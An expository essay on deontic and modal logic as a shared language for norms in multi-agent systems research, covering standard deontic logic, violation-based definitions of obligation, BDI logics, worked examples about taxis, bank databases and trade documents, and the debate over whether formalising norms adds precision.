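# Deontic and modal logic as a common language for norms in agent research, and whether it makes ideas more precise

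## Norms for agents and the modal logic used to write them down

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It belongs to modal logic, the family of logics with operators that qualify a whole statement, such as "necessarily", "it is known that" or "it ought to be that". It became an established field of philosophy after 1951. Since the late 1980s computer scientists have also used it, including researchers who build or model multi-agent systems and want an exact way to write down the rules their agents should follow.

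Here, an agent is a person or program that chooses its own actions, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact. One example is a group of trading programs in an electronic market. Another is driverless taxis together with their passengers and the other traffic on a city's roads. The agents may have different owners and goals, and no central design determines what each will do.

### Rules that agents can break

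Suppose a city wants its driverless taxis to stay under 50 km/h. It could require a limiter that makes higher speeds impossible. Researchers call this a constraint, and they call a system that works by constraints "regimented". Or the city could set a speed limit and fine the taxis that exceed it. The speed limit is a norm. A norm is a rule or standard about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent can violate it.

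The limiter works well only if the designer has foreseen every situation. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that listing constraints for everything desirable and undesirable that can happen is feasible only in small controlled environments. In one of their examples, a taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. In another, a robot guide dog is told to walk forward because the pedestrian light is green, but goes the other way because it has detected a car running the red light. A limiter in the taxi, or hard-wired obedience in the dog, would have led to a worse outcome. They also worry that designers are tempted to turn norms into constraints in digital environments, where it is easier to make an action impossible than on a street, and that this may take away people's basic rights.

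In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) describe norms as soft constraints, which agents can violate, so the system has to monitor behaviour and punish violations or reward compliance. They define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and in which the normative system specifies how far agents may change them. They also point out that permissions are hard to describe as constraints. A prohibition on opening a file restricts what a program may do, but it is hard to see what a permission to open the file restricts.

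Older methods of specifying software did not provide for any of this. Boella and colleagues quote the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that specifications mostly ruled out illegal behaviour, so a designer could not specify what should follow when illegal but possible behaviour occurred. *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's overview of deontic logic and its uses, takes a simple example from the early work in this area. Library borrowers ought to return books within three weeks. If the library's database treats that rule as a constraint on its records, a record of a book that has been out for four weeks is an error. If it treats the rule as a norm, the record is correct, the borrower is at fault, and the library can send a reminder. The database therefore needs a language in which "the book ought to be back" and "the book is not back" can both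 be true.

### Modal operators and possible worlds

Ordinary propositional logic builds statements out of simpler ones with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if ... then"). Whether the whole statement is true depends only on which of its parts are true. The arrow is weaker than the everyday "if", because p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, whether or not p has anything to do with q.

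Whether "necessarily p" is true depends on more than whether p is true. "Two and two make four" and "it rained in Oslo yesterday" may both be true, but only the first is necessarily true. Modal logic therefore adds the operators □, read "necessarily", and ◇, read "possibly". Each can be defined using the other. For example, ◇p means ¬□¬p, because p is possible when it is not necessarily false.

Possible-worlds semantics gives these operators a meaning. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and a list of the basic statements true at each world. Then □p is true at a world when p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p is true when p is true at one or more of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* notes that worlds can stand for situations, stages of a process, states of information or bare points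 in a graph. The meaning of □ depends on how one interprets accessibility. If the accessible worlds are those that fit an agent's information, □ means "the agent knows that". If they are the states to which a given action can lead, □ means "after this action, it is bound to be true that".

For duties, the accessible worlds are the ideal alternatives, in which everything goes as the norms of the starting world require. Logicians then write O ("it is obligatory that") for □ and P ("it is permissible that") for ◇.

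A small example shows how formulas are evaluated. Let k stand for "the taxi keeps to the speed limit" and r for "the taxi takes the ring road". The city has a speed limit but no rule about routes. The model has four worlds, one for each combination of truth values for k and r. In the actual world, w1, the taxi is speeding along the ring road.

| World | k (keeps to the limit) | r (takes the ring road) | Ideal alternatives |
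|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | false | true | w2, w3 |
| w2 | true | true | w2, w3 |
| w3 | true | false | w2, w3 |
| w4 | false | false | w2, w3 |

The formula Ok ∧ ¬k is true at w1 if both halves are true there. The first half, Ok, is true at w1 because k is true at w2 and w3, the only ideal alternatives of w1. The second half, ¬k, is true because k is false at w1. So the whole formula is true at w1, which means that the taxi ought to keep to the limit but does not. The two halves don't contradict each other, because Ok depends on whether k is true at w2 and w3, and ¬k depends only on whether k is true at w1.

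The ring road, by contrast, is optional. Pr is true at w1 because r is true at w2, and P¬r is true at w1 because r is false at w3. Speeding is not permissible, because it occurs in neither ideal alternative.

### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system built on this idea is standard deontic logic, or SDL. Its one basic operator is O, where Op is true at a world if and only if p is true in all that world's ideal alternatives. SDL defines permission and prohibition in terms of O. Pp abbreviates ¬O¬p, so something is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory. Fp abbreviates O¬p, so something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory. SDL adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic.

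- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Given the definition of P, this is the same as Op → Pp: whatever is obligatory is permissible.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is Op. Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory.

The semantics explains why each of them holds. If every ideal alternative makes both p → q and p true, then every one of them makes q true, which is K. Axiom D requires the relation to be serial, meaning that every world has at least one ideal alternative. At a world with none, any statement would be trivially "true in all of them", so the taxi would have a duty both to keep to the limit and to break it. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true at all worlds, including the ideal ones. It does not turn facts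 into duties, because it applies only to theorems, and "the taxi is speeding" is true at w1 but is not a theorem. McNamara and Prakken add that the formulas valid on this semantics are exactly the theorems of SDL, so either the axioms or the models can be used to work out what follows in the system.

For ordinary necessity, □p → p holds, since what must be true is true. Deontic logic does not include the counterpart, Op → p, which would mean that agents always do what they ought to do, and w1 in the taxi model is a counterexample.

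SDL also implies that every logical consequence of a duty is itself a duty. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. For example, since p → (p ∨ q) is a theorem, a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do either that thing or any other. Several of the so-called paradoxes of deontic logic, in which SDL gives absurd results for everyday duties, depend on this inference. Many philosophers also object to axiom D because they think a person can face two real duties that conflict.

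The name "standard" is therefore a little misleading. In their historical survey of deontic logic, Hilpinen and McNamara say that most researchers probably reject at least one thesis of SDL on some prominent reading of O. They treat "standard deontic logic" as a proper name for the system that everyone knows and that people compare their own systems to.

### Obligation defined through violation

In the 1950s Stig Kanger in Sweden and Alan Ross Anderson in the United States separately derived the same logic by defining duty in terms of necessity, instead of adding a special operator for it. Leibniz had come close long before, when he equated what is obligatory with what is necessary for a good person to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out both versions. Kanger adds one constant to ordinary modal logic, d, for "all normative demands are met". He defines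 Op as □(d → p), so p is obligatory when meeting all the demands necessarily involves p. Anderson uses the opposite constant, s, for "a violation has occurred" (at first he meant something closer to "there is a liability to sanction"). He defines Op as □(¬p → s), so p is obligatory when failing to do p necessarily means a violation. If s is simply ¬d, the two definitions are equivalent, because each conditional is the contrapositive of the other. Both men also need to assume that all the demands can be met, ◇d, which yields axiom D.

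In the taxi model, suppose that all four worlds, including the bad ones, are now accessible from w1, and that s is true at w1 and w4. There is no accessible world in which the taxi breaks the limit and no violation has occurred, so □(¬k → s) is true and k is obligatory, as before. But at w3 the taxi avoids the ring road and s is false, so □(¬r → s) is false and taking the ring road is not obligatory.

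Every theorem of SDL is also a theorem here, and no other formula in the language of SDL becomes provable. Some new theorems combine obligation with possibility. One is Op → ◇p, a rough version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". This holds because some accessible world meets all the demands, and if p is obligatory, then p is true at that world.

If necessity implies truth, as Anderson and Kanger intended, the system is stronger than SDL and proves O(Op → p), roughly "it ought to be that duties are fulfilled". Take any world where d is true and suppose Op holds there, which means □(d → p). Since necessity implies truth, d → p is true at that world, and so is p, because d is true there. So Op → p holds wherever all the demands are met, which is what makes Op → p obligatory. SDL cannot prove this formula, and defenders of the reduction can fairly take that as a sign that SDL is too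 weak.

It is less clear whether Anderson and Kanger have explained what a duty is. Kanger's version looks circular as an analysis, because "all normative demands are met" already seems to contain the notion of a duty. Anderson avoids this circularity by referring to sanctions, but his version requires that failing in a duty always makes one liable to punishment, and some duties seem to carry no penalty. These objections don't affect the formal use of the reduction. It appeals to people who specify computer systems because it treats violation as a condition with its own symbol, which lets them state further rules about violations.

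### From von Wright to software agents

Medieval Islamic and European thinkers had already noticed the likeness between duty and necessity. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of "ought" in 1926, though in his system whatever is obligatory is also true. The field in its present form dates from *Deontic Logic* (1951), a paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The paper groups the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden as a family of modal notions, alongside the necessary and the possible, the known and the unknown, and the universal and the existent. Von Wright remarked that logicians had hardly studied the deontic family, and he credited the word "deontic" to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad.

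Unlike SDL, his system took permission as the basic notion and applied its operators to names of kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than to whole statements. He assumed that "A or B" is permitted exactly when at least one of the two is, and that for any act, at least one of the act and its omission is permitted. From these assumptions he derived a mechanical truth-table test for whether a formula of his system is a logical truth.

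Writing norms in symbols made him notice questions that the symbols alone could not settle. He asked whether an act and its omission could both be forbidden, and concluded from ordinary language that they could not, since people will not call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He then asked whether a tautologous act, such as smoking or not smoking, must be obligatory. He thought neither ordinary usage nor logical intuition gave a clear answer, so he left the matter open by declaring that such an act may or may not be obligatory. He also conceded that for some of his theorems it was unclear whether their truth was "a matter of logic or a matter of moral code".

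Hilpinen and McNamara describe two changes that turned von Wright's system into SDL. The first was to attach the operators to propositions, a practice that Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, seems to have begun in 1955. This made it possible to write conditional duties such as p → Oq, which von Wright's grammar had excluded because an act-name cannot stand alone as a statement. The second was to add the necessitation rule, which makes tautologies obligatory. The rule excludes only a code under which nothing is obligatory and everything is permitted, because in von Wright's own system tautologous acts are already obligatory if anything is. It also made deontic logic an ordinary member of a well-studied family of modal logics, so the possible-worlds semantics that Kanger, Jaakko Hintikka and Saul Kripke worked out for that family in the late 1950s and early 1960s gave SDL its models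 too.

Deontic logic moved into computer science a generation later. In 1988 Meyer built a deontic logic of actions out of dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed to reason about what programs do. Others used deontic operators to specify databases, access to files, and systems that must recover from faults. McNamara and Prakken report that Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued in 1993 that deontic logic matters wherever a computer system has to represent and reason about the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. Multi-agent systems fit that description well, because nobody can guarantee that every agent will follow the norms. The biennial DEON conference now brings logicians together with computer scientists, lawyers, linguists and philosophers. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) edited its sixteenth volume of proceedings.

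Researchers also wanted to describe agents' states of mind, not just their duties, in the same kind of language. In 1970 the logician Dana Scott had called the study of systems with a single modal operator "one of the biggest mistakes of all in modal logic", a remark quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic*. He thought deontic logic could yield significant results only when combined with operators for time, necessity and the like. The logics of belief, desire and intention, or BDI logics, combine operators in this way. They start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, and *BDI Logics*, by Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, describes several formal versions.

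The most influential version is Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (1991). In their models, time branches into different futures, and each situation has one set of worlds for the agent's beliefs and another for its goals. An agent believes p when p holds in all its belief worlds, just as p is obligatory in SDL when it holds in all the ideal worlds. Desires may conflict, but Rao and Georgeff require goals to be consistent and the agent to believe that it can achieve them. Intention has its own operator, with the same standing as belief and desire. BDI also refers to a family of programming systems that organise a program around the same notions without necessarily using the logic.

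A formula that combines both kinds of operator can describe a taxi that breaks the speed limit on purpose. If B stands for "the taxi believes that" and I for "the taxi intends that", then B(Ok) ∧ I(¬k) means that the taxi believes it ought to keep to the limit and intends not to. An English sentence expresses this just as briefly, and researchers in the field do not always want the extra symbols. Slavkovik and colleagues study intentional violation, but they decide against a language that specifies each agent's beliefs and goals. They want their approach to cover agents whose inner workings nobody knows, and they say that such an expressive language could be prohibitive.

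Defenders of deontic and modal logic say it gives agent research an exact common language, in which people from different fields can state a norm and work out what follows from it. Critics, especially Bruce Edmonds, who simulates societies on computers, reply that many papers in this style put vague ideas into symbols, prove little with them and lose most of their readers. The two sides disagree about whether writing a norm as a formula makes it more precise.

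## The case for deontic logic as a common language of agent research

People who use these logics know that many of their colleagues are unconvinced. In *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000), Michael Wooldridge admits that some AI researchers consider logic, "to put it crudely", the work of the devil, and the effort spent on it a waste of time. He develops a BDI logic named LORA ("Logic of Rational Agents") in the book and gives several reasons for writing a theory of agents in that form.

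One argument for deontic logic is that a formal language removes ambiguity. Its grammar allows only one reading of each formula, so an author has to choose which meaning to write down. For example, the instruction "the taxi must stop and wait or call the depot" could mean O(s ∧ (w ∨ c)), so that the taxi has to stop and then either wait or call. It could also mean O((s ∧ w) ∨ c), in which case a taxi that calls the depot without stopping has complied.

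Wooldridge also points out that once researchers fix a language, they can prove what it can and cannot express, as logicians have done for various logics of time. Such a study finds, for example, that von Wright's 1951 grammar has no way to write a conditional duty such as p → Oq. Third, axioms and theorems make a theory's assumptions easy to inspect, whereas program code mixes them with details of implementation and control. Finally, anyone who works in logic can use the results of a very old and well-developed branch of mathematics.

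These are good reasons to use some well-understood logic, but they don't show that the logic needs a special operator for duty. Defenders argue for that operator by appealing to cases where duties are violated.

### A database that survives a broken rule

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* (1996), apply the distinction between constraints and norms to stored data, such as a company's employee records. The rule that a person's age never goes down is a hard constraint, so a record that breaks it is wrong. The rules that salaries never fall and that bank accounts stay above zero are soft constraints, and the system must be able to record violations of them. In their version of the library rule, a violation marker V becomes true when a borrower fails to return a book, and a further rule, V → O(pay $2), then obliges the borrower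 to pay a fine.

Frank Dignum had met the problem as a doctoral student, before he knew any deontic logic. He and Sonenberg tell the story in *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS* (multi-agent systems), a reply to Edmonds written as a conversation. Dignum was working on deductive databases, which derive new facts from stored ones. A bank can enforce a rule against overdrafts by refusing any withdrawal that would take the account below zero. But suppose a customer may owe at most $100, already owes $100, and must pay $2 in interest this month. If the bank takes the interest from the account, the debt rises to $102 and breaks the limit. The bank has no way to make the customer pay from elsewhere.

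Let l stand for "the debt is at most $100". Database systems of the time checked their constraints by testing whether the constraints and the data were consistent with each other. After the deduction they are not, since the constraint is l and the balance implies ¬l. In classical logic anything at all follows from such a pair:

1. From l, infer l ∨ r, where r is any statement whatever, such as "every customer has repaid every loan".
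2. From l ∨ r and ¬l, infer r.

Since the same two steps also prove ¬r, the database is useless for answering questions, and in practice the system would halt.

The deontic version stores Ol in place of l. The formula Ol ∧ ¬l is consistent, just as Ok ∧ ¬k was for the speeding taxi. If l is false, the database enters a non-ideal state, but its other contents remain usable. The designer can then write rules for that state, such as that somebody should go to the customer and get the money. Dignum recalls that the implementation was in principle straightforward and needed only standard tools.

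The bank's two rules don't contradict each other, because the customer can deposit money. If they did, SDL would be no help, because axiom D excludes conflicting duties.

| What happens when the interest falls due | Debt afterwards | Interest paid | Debt within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer deposits $2 and the bank deducts the interest | $100 | yes | yes |
| Bank deducts the interest, with no deposit | $102 | yes | no |
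| Bank deducts nothing, with no deposit | $100 | no | yes |

Here i means "the interest is paid". Both i and l are true in the first row, so that row can serve as the ideal alternative for all three. Oi and Ol are then both true even in the second row, where the customer has violated one duty and met the other. If a court froze the account so that nobody could pay in, the first row would no longer be possible. Paying the interest would then always break the limit. A designer who wrote this as O(i → ¬l) could derive O¬l from Oi by axiom K. O¬l and Ol together contradict axiom D, and every formula follows from the contradiction, as it did in the classical database. So SDL handles the bank's problem only as long as the customer can comply with both rules.

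Sonenberg asks whether Dignum needed deontic logic for this. He did not, because most modal logics can be translated into first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", and he could have modelled the bank in that. But first-order logic "would not have given me the concepts of ideal state, violation, etc." that solved the problem. Dignum calls the choice of formal tool entirely pragmatic. Sonenberg adds that knowing a language is expressive enough does not help a modeller find a compact way to write something in it, and that software engineers already accept that a natural notation matters. This is evidence about how one researcher came to an idea, but a programmer who had never heard of deontic logic might have reached much the same design by adding a field marked "overdue".

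The logic Dignum had found could express that a state was not ideal but not why, and it did not distinguish one broken constraint from several, or one breach from repeated breaches. He had to extend it with separate non-ideal states for these cases. He presents it as normal that an available logic models most of a problem and somebody then has to work on the logic to cover the rest.

### When a designer needs it

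Of the bank's rules, only the $100 limit gave Dignum trouble. It needs something like a deontic operator, because breaches will occur and the system must carry on. The ban on overdrafts needs none, because the bank can prevent every breach. This fits Jones and Sergot's criterion that deontic logic is needed for reasoning about the gap between what ought to be and what is. They had already proposed it in *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992), after finding no agreement on what deontic logic was for in computer models of law. They blamed this partly on a preoccupation with the wording of legislation. Under their criterion, a designer has to ask whether the system will ever need to reason about a breach of the rule, even if the rule contains the word "must".

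Their main example was the library regulations of Imperial College London. In a later version of the paper, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), they used the same regulations to extend the argument from law to the specification of computer systems. This supports the case for a common language, since a lawyer and a programmer who both have to describe overdue books face the same problem. *Normative Systems*, a paper on legal norms and the policies of information systems, adopts their view that such norms and policies are alike at the right level of abstraction, and argues that common concepts can express and analyse parts of both.

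The criterion requires deontic logic "in some form or other", which leaves open which logic to use. Even a first-order language with a predicate for violations might count.

### Deriving actions from ideal states

Meyer and colleagues also use the logic to derive duties that nobody wrote down. They distinguish what ought to be, such as a positive balance, from what somebody ought to do, such as making a deposit, and think the two need different logics. For actions they use dynamic logic, in which [a]p means that p is true after every way of performing action a. An action is forbidden if doing it always leads to a violation, V, so Fa is defined as [a]V. It is obligatory if not doing it, written −a, always leads to a violation, so Oa is defined as [−a]V. This extends Anderson's definition of duty from states to actions, and the two kinds of duty can be linked because both definitions use V.

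In the combined logic, Meyer and colleagues report, one can prove that a negative balance implies an obligation to deposit money. Let n stand for "the balance is negative" and d for the act of depositing money. The proof can go like this:

1. The balance ought not to be negative. In Anderson's form this is □(n → V): wherever the balance is negative, there is a violation.
2. If the balance is negative and the customer makes no deposit, it stays negative: n → [−d]n.
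3. By step 1, every state in which the balance stays negative is a state of violation. So n → [−d]V, which by definition is n → Od.

Step 2 is an assumption about banking, and it is false if the customer's employer might pay a salary into the account. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof doesn't show that the deposit will be large enough to end the violation. Both points are easy to see once the argument is in this form, which is the sort of transparency Wooldridge had in mind.

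Their larger example is overseas trade. A seller does not want to ship goods before being paid, and a buyer does not want to pay before the goods arrive. Banks on each side solve this problem using a bill of lading, a document that has only one authentic copy and is evidence of who owns the goods. The carrier gives the bill to the seller in return for the goods. The seller passes it to a bank and gets the money, that bank sells it to the buyer's bank, and the buyer's bank sells it to the buyer, who shows it to the carrier and collects the goods.

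Meyer and colleagues begin with a norm about states: if the carrier has the goods, the seller ought to have the bill. If a seller without the bill hands over the goods and the carrier does not hand over the bill in the same step, the carrier has the goods and the seller still has no bill, which violates the norm. In that situation, the logic therefore yields a prohibition on handing over the goods without getting the bill in return, a conclusion most traders could reach without a proof.

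The next stage gives a less obvious result. The seller must give the bill to the bank, but another norm requires the seller to have the money whenever the bank has the bill. If the bank does not pay at the moment it receives the bill, the seller is obliged to hand over the bill but forbidden to hand it over and do nothing more. With a single violation marker, the formulas would not show which norm was violated. Meyer and colleagues give each norm its own marker, much as Dignum needed separate non-ideal states, and can then state both the obligation and the prohibition without contradiction. A trader might not call a short wait for the money a violation, but the derivation identifies the stage at which the seller has given up the proof of ownership and received nothing for it.

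### Auditing trade without paper

Dignum's second example comes from the same trade procedures. When companies began to trade electronically, they had to decide whether to copy every paper document into an electronic message or drop some. In *A Formal Analysis of Auditing Principles for Electronic Trade Procedures*, Bons, Dignum and colleagues (2000) start from the fact that new trading partners have no prior reason to trust each other. The documents let each side verify that the other has done its part. Auditors have principles for checking whether a procedure gives enough protection, such as the principle that goods and money should change hands at the same time.

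According to Dignum, the researchers restated the auditors' rules in a logic with several modal operators, including operators for knowledge, and found a few principles behind them. One was that both parties should know the same things about how far the procedure has got, and that neither should be able to deny knowing them. If K_S means "the seller knows that" and K_B means "the buyer knows that", the first half of this principle is roughly K_S p ↔ K_B p for every statement p about the progress of the deal. A designer who knows that a document serves to equalise knowledge can ask whether an electronic message would do this as well, or whether some other step already does. In *Modeling the Dynamics of Transferable Obligations in Business Procedures*, Tan and Thoen address the same redesign problem by combining deontic logic with a logic of action.

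Of Dignum's examples, this one comes closest to showing that people learned something from formalising norms that were already in use. But the principle can be stated in one English sentence, and no one seems to have checked whether an experienced auditor would have given the same answer if asked what the documents were for. Dignum makes a weaker claim about the paradoxes of deontic logic. Struggling with them alerted him to problems that he met again in agent research, such as how to balance social rules and personal autonomy, or how to describe a procedure without knowing every situation in which people will carry it out. He does not think anyone has to study logic to notice these problems.

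### Who owes what to whom

In SDL, the operator O does not identify an agent. Ol means that the debt ought to stay within the limit, but it does not specify who must keep it there or who may complain, which matters in a society of agents. Fasli (2004), in *Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?*, writes O(a, b, φ) for "a is obligated to b to bring about φ". She calls a the bearer of the obligation and b the counterparty. Either can be a single agent or a group, and a special symbol for the whole society lets the same operator express general norms. Obligations usually come with rights. Right(b, a, ψ) means that b has the right ψ over a, where ψ may be a sanction that b can impose.

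She uses these pieces to define social commitment. Agent a is committed to b to bring about φ when a has the obligation to b, b has a right over a, a intends φ, and the two mutually believe all of this (each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on). A collective commitment, by contrast, is the internal commitment of a group. It requires that every member is socially committed to the group, that the group mutually intends to achieve φ, and that the members mutually believe they have this intention.

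Fasli complains that researchers use "social commitment" and "collective commitment" interchangeably, and her definitions separate them. She describes a professor who gives two doctoral students parts of a project without telling them the overall aim, or even that the other student exists. Each student has a social commitment to the professor, but the three have no collective commitment to the project, because the students cannot share an intention they don't know about. With these definitions as a common language, two researchers who disagreed about whether this is a "committed team" could find out whether they disagreed about the case or only about the meaning of the term.

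The notation also exposes a slip. The sanction ψ appears in the definition of social commitment but not in the expression being defined. Because letters in an axiom normally stand for any formula, the definition as written gives the counterparty a right to impose any sanction on anyone who makes a commitment. Fasli evidently means a particular sanction, as in her example, so the slip is easy to fix. Few readers would have noticed it in an English paragraph about "the right to impose sanctions".

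Her example is John, a doctoral student who plays football for the Aces on Sundays. On Friday his supervisor, Sandy, asks him to finish a paper by Monday morning. He owes the paper to Sandy, who may otherwise hold up his progress, and the game to the Aces, who may otherwise exclude him. Unlike the bank's customer, he believes that he cannot do both. If SDL's single O covered both duties, axiom D would rule the situation out. With an operator that names the parties, a logic can apply D to each pair of parties separately, so that John can owe incompatible things to different people. He would rather be excluded from the team than have trouble with his doctorate, so he drops the commitment to play and tells the Aces. His obligation to them lapses. They still have the right to exclude him but, having a lenient policy, decide not to.

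A reader can follow this story without the formulas, and Fasli acknowledges their limits. The formulas give a static picture, so she has to supply the order of events in phrases such as "On Friday morning". They do not explain how groups form, or who is responsible when a group fails to meet an obligation. She wants researchers to use such a framework as a specification for simulations, whose results could show its flaws. She concedes that her paper would fail the test Edmonds sets for papers of this kind.

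### Symbols that depend on their English reading

Some defenders of formal analysis also strongly criticise symbols that explain nothing. *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (Jones, Artikis and Pitt, 2012) gives the example of normative power, the capacity to change what other people may or must do, or their legal status. Registrars can marry people, and some officials can validate wills or appoint others to posts. Having such a power differs from having permission to use it. A registrar who marries a couple against the registry office's instructions has done something forbidden, but the couple may well be married. Since the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld classified such legal relations in 1913, logicians have analysed several of them with a small set of modal operators.

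In 2010 Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles published a model of normative power for multi-agent systems that did not use this work. Its key element is a set of predicates called "mandators". A mandator of the form professor(x) means that any agent in the role of professor is able to exercise the power, for example by placing a student under an obligation to write a conference paper. Jones and colleagues object that the model never explains what it is to be able to exercise a normative power, and leaves this to the English reading of the symbol. Oren, Luck and Miles went straight from an informal description to a first-order representation, presumably because it was easy to compute with, so nobody can tell what they simplified or whether a program built on the model matches how real powers work.

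They see the same habit in the standard American model of role-based access control, a way of deciding what each user of a computer system may do. Its description begins with the statement that "the basic role concept is simple", with permissions attached to roles and users assigned to roles. It soon adds that roles may represent tasks, responsibilities and qualifications, which brings in obligations as well as permissions.

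Jones and colleagues propose working in three stages. Researchers should first analyse the concept in a language chosen for what it can express, even if a computer can't handle it. Modal logic is their example, though they say it is not the only suitable tool. Researchers should then write a simpler version that a computer can run, knowing exactly what they have left out, and only then build the working system.

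Their complaint also applies to some of the modal work. The O of SDL has truth conditions and axioms, so anyone who writes Ol can work out what else follows. But Fasli's 2004 article leaves out the semantics of her operators and refers readers to her other papers, so anyone who has only the article must rely largely on the English words "has the right" to know what Right means. Even in the bank database, l is just a letter, and the bank has to decide whether a debt of $100 plus unpaid interest counts as "at most $100" before anyone writes the formula.

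## The case that these logics do not clarify ideas in practice

Edmonds first objected to papers that presented a formal logic and no results at the 2002 workshop RASTA ("Regulated Agent-Based Social Systems: Theory and Applications"). Dignum, Edmonds and Sonenberg (2004), in *The Use of Logic in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, recall that the social scientist Rosaria Conte defended the logics as an attempt to build a much-needed social theory, while others said that logic had been useful in their own work. Edmonds then put his objections in writing in *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*.

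He does not object to logic itself. He cites with approval SDML, a modelling language whose designers chose a logic because it lets large sets of interdependent rules fire consistently. He contrasts this pragmatic attitude with a philosophical one, whose followers look for the one true logic and keep adjusting it to match correct inference in natural language. He thinks AI researchers have mostly followed the philosophers, which has led to a recognisable type of paper in which the author introduces a logic, or extends one to cover a few more examples, without proving anything substantial with it or applying it.

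### Logics that nobody puts to use

Edmonds compares such a paper to an imaginary one about a simulation, in which the author describes the program and explains its design but has never run it and has no results. Edmonds thinks that nobody would find this satisfactory, and that readers accept it in a paper about a logic only because the formulas look impressive.

For a logic, the counterpart of running the program is proving something that was not obvious or solving a problem. Suppose an author defines operators for the duties and intentions of driverless taxis and shows that B(Ok) ∧ I(¬k) describes a taxi that speeds on purpose. This gives readers a notation for something they already understood. If the author then used the same operators to state the rule that a taxi must give way to any taxi on its right, and proved that when four taxis reach a crossroads together all four are obliged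 to wait, the proof would expose a gap in the traffic rules.

Edmonds does not name or count the papers he has in mind, so his claim that they are common rests on his own impression. He invites readers to check this by looking through the workshop's proceedings and asking whether each conclusion reports anything beyond what the author did and why.

Edmonds is more specific in his 2002 review of Wooldridge's *Reasoning about Rational Agents*. He calls the book an excellent introduction for students of the BDI approach and grants that its formal apparatus is a clear means of expression. But he finds few proofs in it, all of them simple consequences of the definitions, and no useful results about how agents behave. He credits Wooldridge with ruling out the use of LORA, the book's logic, to specify, verify or implement any system large enough to tackle real problems. Wooldridge also raises the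 difficulty of validating the BDI framework, then presents logic as a powerful tool for the investigation. Edmonds replies that clarity and precision don't help with validation, since a theory can describe agents precisely and still be wrong about them.

A textbook is a weak test of a research field because it is meant to explain a way of working, and this one does not aim to present new theorems. But the point about validation applies beyond this textbook. If a taxi company writes a formula for exactly when its taxis intend to obey the speed limit, the formula is no evidence that the taxis work that way.

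Logicians in AI had already made a similar demand of themselves. In *Logics of Mental Attitudes in AI* (1994), Yoav Shoham and S. B. Cousins called for "no notation without exploitation". Shoham had himself published logics of time, knowledge and belief. The phrase echoes the title of McDermott's *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (1978), which argued for systematic rules that specify what the expressions of a notation stand for. SDL meets McDermott's demand because it has a possible-worlds semantics. But a paper can use SDL correctly and still fail Shoham and Cousins's test if it does nothing with the formulas after writing them down.

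Dignum and Sonenberg answer the comparison with the slogan "No experimentation without explanation". Social simulators often let their agents learn and adapt, which can make it unclear whether the outcome is an interesting phenomenon or a direct result of the modeller's initial choices. By Edmonds's standard, they say, such simulations are premature too. Edmonds, in *Comments on "A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS"*, accepts the slogan and adds "No published explanation without experimentation". Taken literally, this is stricter than he needs. He says in the same comment that he would not complain about a purely formal paper that demonstrated its generality, potential relevance and inferential power, and an author could do that with proofs alone.

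Dignum and Sonenberg also argue that conceptual progress need not wait for an implementation, which can take a long time to build. Meanwhile, colleagues can find mistakes in the model on paper, just as software engineers check requirements before the software exists. Their example is their work with David Kinny on the difference between desires and goals. They had argued that agent designers need to represent both, particularly in open systems where independently built agents cooperate and compete, and where obligations also influence what an agent sets out to do. They first recorded these intuitions informally, then used logic, "albeit tentatively", to make them more precise. The example shows that people can make progress without building a system, but it is weaker evidence that the logic helped, since they had drawn the distinction before they wrote the formulas.

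Their other reply is that a formalisation can be useful because it fails. Edmonds opens his paper with the saying that to a person with a hammer, every screw looks like a nail. Dignum answers that deontic logic gave him a screwdriver that fitted some parts of his database problem, and that the parts it didn't fit showed him he also needed a way to tell one violation from several. This is a good reason to try formalising a problem, but Dignum found the misfit because he had a real database to model. An author who tests a logic only on examples chosen to suit it is much less likely to find a misfit.

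### Being able to express an idea

Many papers recommend a logic because it can express something, such as a commitment between two agents. Edmonds considers this a very weak reason. Set theory and classical first-order logic can already express every known formal system, though with varying difficulty, so if any logic can capture commitment, they can too.

He does not conclude that everybody should use the general systems. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that can in principle carry out any computation, but nobody writes software for one because the work would be impossibly cumbersome. Every formal system makes some things easy to build and others hard, so the only reason to invent a new one is practical. Showing that a new logic can express commitment does not show that it helps anybody reason about commitments.

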